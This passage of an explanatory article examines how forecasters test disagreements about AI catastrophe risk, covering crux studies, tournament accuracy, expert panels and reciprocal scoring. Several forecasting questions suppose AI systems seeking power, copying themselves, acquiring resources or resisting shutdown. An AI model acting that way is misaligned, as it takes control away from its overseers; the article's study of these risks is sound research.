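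The maximum depends heavily on the starting estimate. It is 0.50 for an estimate of 20% and 0.009 for an estimate of 0.12%, because a person who is nearly sure of the outcome expects to learn little even from being told what it will be. Using percentages of the maximum makes the two cases comparable.

Very alarming events can make poor cruxes when they are unlikely. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 1.3%, more than ten times the starting figure, if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so the question had about 0.01% of the maximum possible value as a crux.

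The formula can also mislead if a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who starts at 10%, thinks through one crux, and finds that the conditional probabilities imply 13%. Molly keeps such inconsistencies in the calculation, reasoning that a crux that changed the expert's mind must be informative. But this gives credit to irrelevant events. If the expert would say 13% whether or not the crux happened, the formula still scores the crux at 1.4% of the maximum, even though learning whether it happened would tell the expert nothing. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking only for the probability if the crux happens and calculating the probability if it doesn't, as Rosenberg and colleagues did.

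### Interviewing experts for better questions

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a population below 5,000. The interviewer then asked for valuable cruxes, meaning events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot, usually for three dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The answers formed a tree in which each event branched into what might follow it.

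The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters screened them, spending about a minute on each, and then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. Eleven worried experts each rated a random selection from the shortlist, so only four to six of them rated each question. The superforecasters' average estimate of the extinction risk was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%. The table shows the average value of selected questions as a percentage of the value of knowing the final outcome.

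| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers have to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
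| Experts judge that a pathogen able to threaten extinction will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, while safety looks very hard and gets little political attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and, by the available tests, aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| A machine outscores graduate students in an exam ("intelligence parity") | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

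The superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, such as whether a language model would beat a chess grandmaster. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as valuable, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce (*p* = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as valuable, but with so few questions and raters that could easily have been luck (*p* = 0.10). Some advantage was to be expected, because the websites don't choose questions for their value as cruxes. Even so, the average interview question due by 2030 was only 1.2% as valuable as full knowledge.

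One person's answer also had a large effect on the result. One superforecaster's answer gave the top question for 2030, about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, a score of 25% of the maximum, while the other seven superforecasters' answers gave it about 0.5% on average. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%, so the event accounted for half of this forecaster's total extinction risk. Without that answer, the ninefold advantage would be roughly sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues kept it in because an outlier in a small group may represent a view shared by a minority of a larger one. None of the differences between individual questions on the shortlist was statistically significant.

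The ratings weren't stable either. Two months before the main survey, the same superforecasters had given their one-minute answers to most of the same questions. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a question's value in the first round and in the second was 0.03. In the first round, every superforecaster judged a question about revenue from deep learning to be worthless, but it ranked second in the main survey. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, but most of that is probably due to a single question that received one very high rating in both rounds. Some of the change may reflect better thinking, since the superforecasters had 20 minutes instead of one, but the ranking might change again after another two months.

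Several events together could change people's estimates more than any one of them. Seven of the superforecasters gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of four leading cruxes: the deaths of a million people, the exclusion from ordinary life, the power-seeking system and the feasible pathogen. By then their average estimate of extinction risk had risen to 0.94%, mostly because one of them had gone from 1% to 4.2%. If none of the four happened, the average would fall to about a third of that. If all four happened, it would rise to about 10%, still below the experts' average before any of them had happened.

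Interviewing people and writing the questions took a lot of work, though software may be able to do some of it. Molly reports a small contest at a 2023 forecasting event. People rated one another's cruxes alongside others written by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the model's cruxes as more informative.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

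A crux can be valuable to two forecasters without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated a value of discrimination, which is the forecasters' present disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the crux's answer is known. A negative value means they should expect to disagree more. The disagreement between estimates *a* and *b* is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*), the sum of what each forecaster would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. If the forecasters give the crux different probabilities, the calculation uses a compromise between the two probabilities.

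In an invented example, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree almost entirely about whether the growth will happen, so finding out would remove 99% of their disagreement.

The sceptics and the worried group found no nearer event that was likely to bring their forecasts much closer together. The participants and researchers suggested about 250 cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. One of the best for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid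 being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The median worried participant gave the crux a 25% chance of happening, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. If it happened, the median worried participant would still put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, while the median sceptic would put it at only 1%. If a sceptic with the median answers accepted the worried group's 25% chance for the crux and kept everything else the same, their estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Alice, by contrast, would move to 40% if she accepted Bob's forecast of growth. So most of the dispute between the groups is about what would follow from a dangerous AI system, and finding one by 2030 would not resolve it.

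Here too, how much the gap narrows depends on how it is measured. If METR reported such abilities, the worried group's median would fall from about 250 times the sceptics' to 25 times, but the difference in percentage points would be almost the same as before.

Most other cruxes mattered to one side only. The median worried participant would cut their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 2% if experts chosen by that group agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The median sceptic would not change their estimate. Sceptics cared more about the development of lethal technologies and about AI interfering in elections. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, the absence of any aligned, generally capable AI by 2070 would make the experts more worried on average and the superforecasters less worried,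 perhaps because the superforecasters took it to mean that nobody had built generally capable AI at all.

The median member of each group saw six questions as having no value for predicting extinction. These included whether US economic growth would average 4% a year to 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, both common topics in public debate about AI.

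The most valuable question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics asked whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the worried group asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates had halved. It's reasonable to treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information, but these questions are weak tests of the estimates because their answers depend on other people's opinions about 2100.

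The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that strong disagreements may rarely have a single decisive crux, since people who had one would probably have settled it already. The example of Alice and Bob shows that a decisive crux is possible. But they would only need to learn that they disagree about growth, and then each could ask what the other knows about it. The 22 participants did not find a decisive crux in eight weeks.

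### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes, and the median worried participant gave 40%.

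The question changed both the period and the outcomes, so the answers don't show directly which change mattered more. Another question suggests it was mainly the period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, and the other group's was 32%. Dropping the requirement that nearly everyone die raised the sceptics' figure, but the groups still disagreed widely when the deadline was 2100.

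Both groups expect powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups differ over when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median worried participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Many sceptics think that physical tasks will hold AI back, that society will respond to early dangers, and that killing everyone would be hard and take a long time.

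This makes part of the dispute easier to test and part of it harder. If humans are plainly still in charge in 2060, the worried group's median date will have been too early. But a sceptic who expects most of the danger to come after 2100 could be right that this century will pass without disaster and still expect one later, which no one now alive would see.

### Agreeing on a milestone but not on its consequences

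A nearer event that could lead to the final outcome is a sharp acceleration in AI progress, which might happen if AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. In a pilot survey published in 2025 by METR, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, meaning that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

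The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power and better methods in a single number. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need only half as much power for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. But someone has to decide when two very different models are equally capable. In the survey, an imagined panel of experts would decide this by comparing the models' economic value.

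The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Participants then gave new estimates, assuming tests had shown AI systems outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. Success at research tasks lasting about a day would have changed either group's estimates little, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

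The experts and superforecasters agreed about the acceleration but not about its effects on the world. Both groups also estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in one year and an increase in disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. In their written reasons, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived and would change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided about whether it had arrived, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

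The survey had 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians could easily change in a larger survey. But as in the 2023 study, the two sides can find an observation that brings them closer to agreement about the next step, while they still disagree about the consequences of that step.

### Milestones met only in letter

A crux also has to keep its meaning when someone writes rules for resolving it. The Metaculus question on "intelligence parity" is whether, before 2040, a machine will outscore at least two of three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science in a two-hour exam. Everyone taking the exam may use the internet, and the examiners are supposed to choose questions that favour the humans. A machine could pass without being able to run a laboratory or carry out a year-long project, abilities that would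 matter much more for its power over the world. And if nobody holds the exam, the question resolves as "ambiguous", however capable machines are by then.

The leading crux for 2030 has a similar weakness. The expert who proposed it had in mind people losing control of their lives to AI, with serious harm and an inadequate response from society. Under the final rules, the crux is met if AI systems in one country keep 1% of the population from a significant part of their money for a year. According to the question's notes, British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019 and 2020 over possible financial crime. If each account belonged to a different person, that was about 1.2% of the population. A bank's fraud-detection software could therefore meet the crux by making ordinary decisions, provided the accounts stayed frozen long enough. If that happened, anyone who had planned to raise their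 estimate of extinction risk tenfold when the crux was met would have good reason to hesitate.

People may also have different events in mind when they answer the same question. If a question asks what they would think if an AI system resisted being shut down, worried participants might imagine a system defying powerful governments, while sceptics might imagine a harmless incident that satisfied the wording. Their conditional probabilities would then differ even if they agreed about what each kind of incident would imply about the final outcome. One participant in the 2023 study complained that the answer to a question about AI models "demonstrating" dangerous subgoals depended entirely on who was judging, and called the resulting forecast "essentially meaningless".

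Tighter rules can prevent some of this, but a question that counts only clear cases of an AI system fighting for control is less likely to resolve "yes", which usually reduces its value of information. The researchers adjusted thresholds in their 75 questions partly to keep the answers from being too predictable.

### Whether people would change their minds as promised

Even a clear answer is useful only if forecasters respond to it as they said they would. Many of the superforecasters at first struggled to make consistent conditional forecasts. Some gave answers implying that extinction and the crux together were more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible, and the survey software had to prompt them to revise. When the same people rated the 2030 questions in two rounds, two months apart, the correlation between their conditional estimates was only 0.2. Someone whose stated response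 changes that much in two months is unlikely to follow it exactly several years later.

Before a crux resolves, a forecaster's estimate may move so far for other reasons that nobody can tell whether the promised revision took place. During the eight weeks of the 2023 project, six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them explained that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. One went from 60% to 30% before any of the cruxes had reached its deadline. Researchers could isolate the effect of a crux by asking for one estimate just before the answer is known and another just after. McCaslin and colleagues propose to survey their participants again as the questions resolve, and written commitments to update, discussed later, would make it more obvious when a forecaster avoids a promised revision.

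Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the exercise to the public. Forecasters estimate the chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, the chance of each of four leading cruxes, and the chance of extinction with and without each crux. With more forecasters, the results would depend less on one person's answer, and a public record would let researchers compare forecasters' later estimates with the ones they said they would give.

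Even if forecasters revise exactly as promised, a crux tests only their forecasts of the crux itself. On the METR question, a "yes" would favour the worried group's 25% over the sceptics' 1% by 25 to 1, and a "no" would favour the sceptics' forecast by 0.99/0.75, or about 1.3 to 1. But when a crux happens and a forecaster moves from 3% to 12%, the event doesn't show whether 12% was the right conditional probability.

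## Does accuracy on short-range AI questions carry over to long-range estimates?

Researchers can also test the people who make the estimates, by checking who is most accurate on questions that resolve soon. Giving more weight to those people's estimates for 2100 makes sense only if their accuracy carries over to long-range questions.

The largest study of the problem is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and related subjects, with deadlines from a couple of years ahead to 2100. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and the rules rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. In four stages, participants forecast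 alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

The organisers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The superforecasters' median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the domain experts' was 3%. For extinction from any cause, the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1% and 6%. In comments on that announcement, some participants blamed the format for the lack of persuasion. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and forgetting the subject by then. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.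 The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. The gap between the medians may therefore partly reflect who signed up and who stayed.

### The first 38 answers

Thirty-eight of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI systems achieved.

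| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and no single result favoured the experts by more than 3.7 to 1.

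On climate technology, the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about technology.

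Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best group and the worst could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in either group did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

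### A correlation near zero

The institute also divided the participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The more accurate groups did not give consistently higher or lower estimates. The correlations between accuracy and the various long-range estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

With 169 people, chance alone will often produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction, so the result makes a strong relationship between these scores and these beliefs unlikely. Beliefs could still be related to real skill, because a score from 38 questions depends partly on luck, especially if several answers share a cause. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as only 0.15.

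The participants' similar ability makes such a relationship even harder to detect. The typical member of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the tournament mostly left out weak forecasters. Suppose skill varied half as much among the participants as in the wider population. A correlation of 0.3 in that population would then be about 0.16 among the participants, and luck would reduce it to about 0.08, too small for a study of this size to detect. The questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so someone who understood language models very well but knew nothing about hydrogen could have ended up with an average score.

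More questions would reduce the role of luck, but they might not reveal a relationship between short-range accuracy and long-range estimates. The tournament report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Karger and colleagues similarly found that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts only at long range. If worried and unworried people give nearly the same answers about the next few years, they will get nearly the same scores, however many questions they answer.

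The institute compared forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions with their beliefs about 2100, because nobody can yet measure the accuracy of forecasts about 2100. Even a strong correlation would therefore not have shown that short-range accuracy carries over. If the best short-range forecasters had all put the risk at 0.1%, a reader would still have had to assume that their skill extended to 2100.

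The result does weaken the popular arguments that the superforecasters' figure deserves more trust because of their record and that the experts' figure deserves more trust because AI surprised them less. A commenter on the tournament's announcement countered the first argument by noting that several of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that the performers belonged to overlapping communities.

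### A panel that answers every month

The institute has since started a study with many more questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The surveys began in June 2025 and will run for at least three years. The organisers base part of participants' pay on proper scoring rules, applied to questions with checkable answers. Some questions resolved as early as the end of 2025 and others run to 2040 or beyond, so the organisers can look again for a link between short-range accuracy and long-range beliefs. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, so their scores should differ more than if they all gave similar answers.

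In April and May 2026 the panel repeated one of its first questions, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Participants answered on a scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture and the Industrial Revolution at level 9, so level 9 roughly corresponds to transformative AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who took part both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The average expert's probability of level 9 or above moved less, from 32% to 35%, though the two surveys behind those figures did not include exactly the same experts.

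These revisions suggest that forecasters themselves treat recent progress as evidence about 2040. They can't show whether the revisions were right, because the organisers consider the question too subjective to resolve. (Votes by panellists will decide another, disputed question about which of three scenarios best describes 2030.)

The same survey asked for forecasts of AI systems' "time horizon" at the end of 2026. METR, which measures it, defines the time horizon as the length of software task, in human expert working time, that a system completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a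 preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This took the record more than four-fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the median expert's forecast.

The superforecasters in this panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts. The median forecast in both groups is an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Because these forecasts are so close, later events will provide little evidence about which group understands AI better, although they may still show which individuals do.

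### The Riemann hypothesis and the two-year rule

The score on a short-range question can also depend on details that have little to do with AI. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave AI a 20.4% chance by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 20.5%. For 2040, the median expert said 60%, a quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

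AI solved two of the problems within about fourteen months. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. Scientific American reports that the solution met the Clay Institute's wording of the problem but used a method that some experts may regard as a loophole. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's Claude model in about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists certified the proof the next day with Lean, a language in which computers can check each logical step.

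The forecasting question, however, has not resolved. Under its rules, the answer is "yes" only if there are "credible reports by CMI", the Clay Institute, that someone has found a solution. If people worked with the AI, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. For the Riemann hypothesis this second condition should be easy to meet, since Alpöge says that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. The first is harder. The Clay Institute considers a prize only after the solution has appeared in a suitable publication, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that these rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

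The question doesn't make clear whether a public statement from the Clay Institute would be enough or whether the institute must first apply its prize rules. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, assumed the latter. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he gave only 2% for the end of 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030. He also notes that the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, received the prize seven years after publication. With a similar delay, the Clay Institute would not recognise the Riemann proof until at least 2033, and the question for 2030 could resolve "no" four years after the proof appeared. Someone who thought AI incapable of such mathematics would then get a better Brier score than someone who correctly expected a proof in 2026 but overlooked the prize rules.

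On the mathematics alone, the panel expected the breakthrough too late. But its 20% forecast allowed for some chance of an early success, and some panellists may have lowered their forecasts because of the prize rules. The two groups' medians also differ by a tenth of a percentage point, so the result can't favour either group. Individual forecasters are easier to tell apart. Mayland, for example, had given most weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A rival company solved one about twenty months after he said this.

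### One year ahead

Forecasters have done better when predicting just one year ahead with a trend to follow. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI for the end of that year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

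| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
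| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks, but about half the actual figure for revenue and more than three times the actual figure for public concern. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and it did. So even within a single year, good forecasts of test scores did not guarantee good forecasts of AI revenue or of how dangerous developers would judge their AI to be.

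The survey also found no significant difference in accuracy on benchmark questions between people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later. The first group predicted faster progress, but the two groups' mean scores were close, at −0.014 and 0.059 on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2 (*p* = 0.39). Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about when machines will replace workers, because some think the tests resemble real work much more closely than others do.

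### From speed to danger

There is still a good reason to expect some transfer. Someone who understands why AI systems improve can use that understanding to forecast next year's test scores, when AGI will arrive and how long people will have to prepare for it. If it produces bad forecasts of test scores, there is less reason to trust the other forecasts. Experts also think faster progress is more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on major risks, their median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

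Those two figures also show that the expected speed of progress can explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. A forecaster who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80% would have an overall estimate of 3.6%. If surprising benchmark results reversed the two chances, the estimate would rise to 8.4%, slightly more than double. Even a change from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would multiply the estimate by no more than five. The medians for AI extinction in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of eight, and the medians for existential catastrophe in the 2023 study by a factor of 167. Most of the second gap, at least, must come from disagreement about what powerful AI would do and how people would respond.

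Tournament participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. Beliefs about AI progress can't easily explain the higher estimates for nuclear war. A general view of how fragile civilisation is could, but no AI benchmark tests that view.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasts of existential risk suffer from slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Benchmarks are a reasonable proxy for the speed of AI progress but a poor one for its danger. A sceptic who gave a very low estimate in 2022 because powerful AI seemed unlikely this century should therefore raise it, since the past four years are strong evidence against that reasoning. But the benchmark results contradict very little of what a sceptic believed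 if they always expected powerful AI and thought people would keep it under control.

### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The institute will then be able to check whether the people who did well on questions due by 2025 also did well on questions eight years ahead. This would test transfer much more directly than comparing short-range accuracy with long-range beliefs. The result would still need careful interpretation, because someone who expected rapid AI progress in 2022 could be right in both periods because of that single judgment.

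One of the questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so the answer depends on one person's opinion. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91).

Questions about AI's effects may be more useful, since the disagreement over risk is mostly about effects. The tournament asked about labour force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services. A forecaster who got the benchmarks right but the economy wrong would have shown a weakness in predicting AI's effects from its capabilities. Questions about disasters will probably be less informative, because most forecasts of existential risk by 2030 were so low that survival will barely change anyone's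 score, and both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each. The institute plans another comparison when the questions for 2050 resolve, fifty years before the estimates for 2100 can be checked.

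## Can other forecasters or market prices stand in for the missing outcome?

An organiser who can't wait for the outcome can grade an estimate against other people's forecasts or judgments, which is called intersubjective scoring. The organiser can also compare the estimate with market prices, because anyone who buys a 30-year bond has to take some view of the next 30 years. Either comparison gives a result within weeks, but the other forecasters or the investors may be wrong.

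### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method for questions that nobody will be able to resolve. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two groups that have no contact. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organiser pays them more the closer they come to it. The payment doesn't depend on the event, so the organiser can pay without waiting for the outcome. Karger and colleagues expect people to do well by forecasting the event as carefully as they can, because each person knows that the other group contains careful forecasters doing the same.

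A careless answer can earn the same reward as a careful one if everyone gives it. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In this simplified example, they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all three say 0, none of them can gain by switching, because switching alone would lose the prize. The same is true if all three say 100 million or 500 million, so the two careless answers are as stable as the careful one.

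Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers with a few assumptions. Anna does the modelling whatever the others do, and the prize is large enough to justify the effort. Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three does this. Everyone believes that anyone who does the modelling will reach the same answer. An answer of 0 or 100 million then can't win, so Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling too.

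For AI catastrophe, the weakest assumption is that careful people reach the same answer. In the 2023 study, the sceptics and the worried group were still far apart after eight weeks of argument. So if Bob knows only that Anna has worked hard on the question, he still has to guess which group she agrees with.

### Two trials of the method

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The table shows the typical error in each group, in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower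 numbers are better.

| Basis of the prizes | People | Error of best guesses | Error over the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the outcome (the superforecasters themselves) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The people who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did as well on their best guesses as the people who predicted the outcome (*p* = 0.40). They did slightly worse on the full range of forecasts, which also included each person's low and high estimates (*p* = 0.03). Both groups clearly beat the lottery group.

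This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it would work for questions about 2100. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on what happened on June 30, so the people predicting their forecasts had a target that depended on the facts. If two groups predicted each other's estimates of extinction by 2100, neither would have a reason to expect the other's estimates to be checked against what happened.

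The second trial used two real groups of about a dozen skilled forecasters each. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, they predicted American deaths from COVID-19 with no change in policy and then under each of 13 policies, two of which combined several measures. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so those forecasts couldn't be scored in the usual way. The two groups ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They thought a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, over 40,000 that year.

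Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low rank given to a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the groups' favourite single policy, a stay-at-home order, although Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

### Errors that the scores don't catch

The forecasts of deaths without a new policy could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median was about 280,000 for 2020 and 110,000 for 2021, but the actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. Someone who had foreseen the 2021 deaths and reported that forecast would have earned less than someone who shared the general optimism. Payments depended on the distances between forecasts, so they would not change if everyone's forecast were wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

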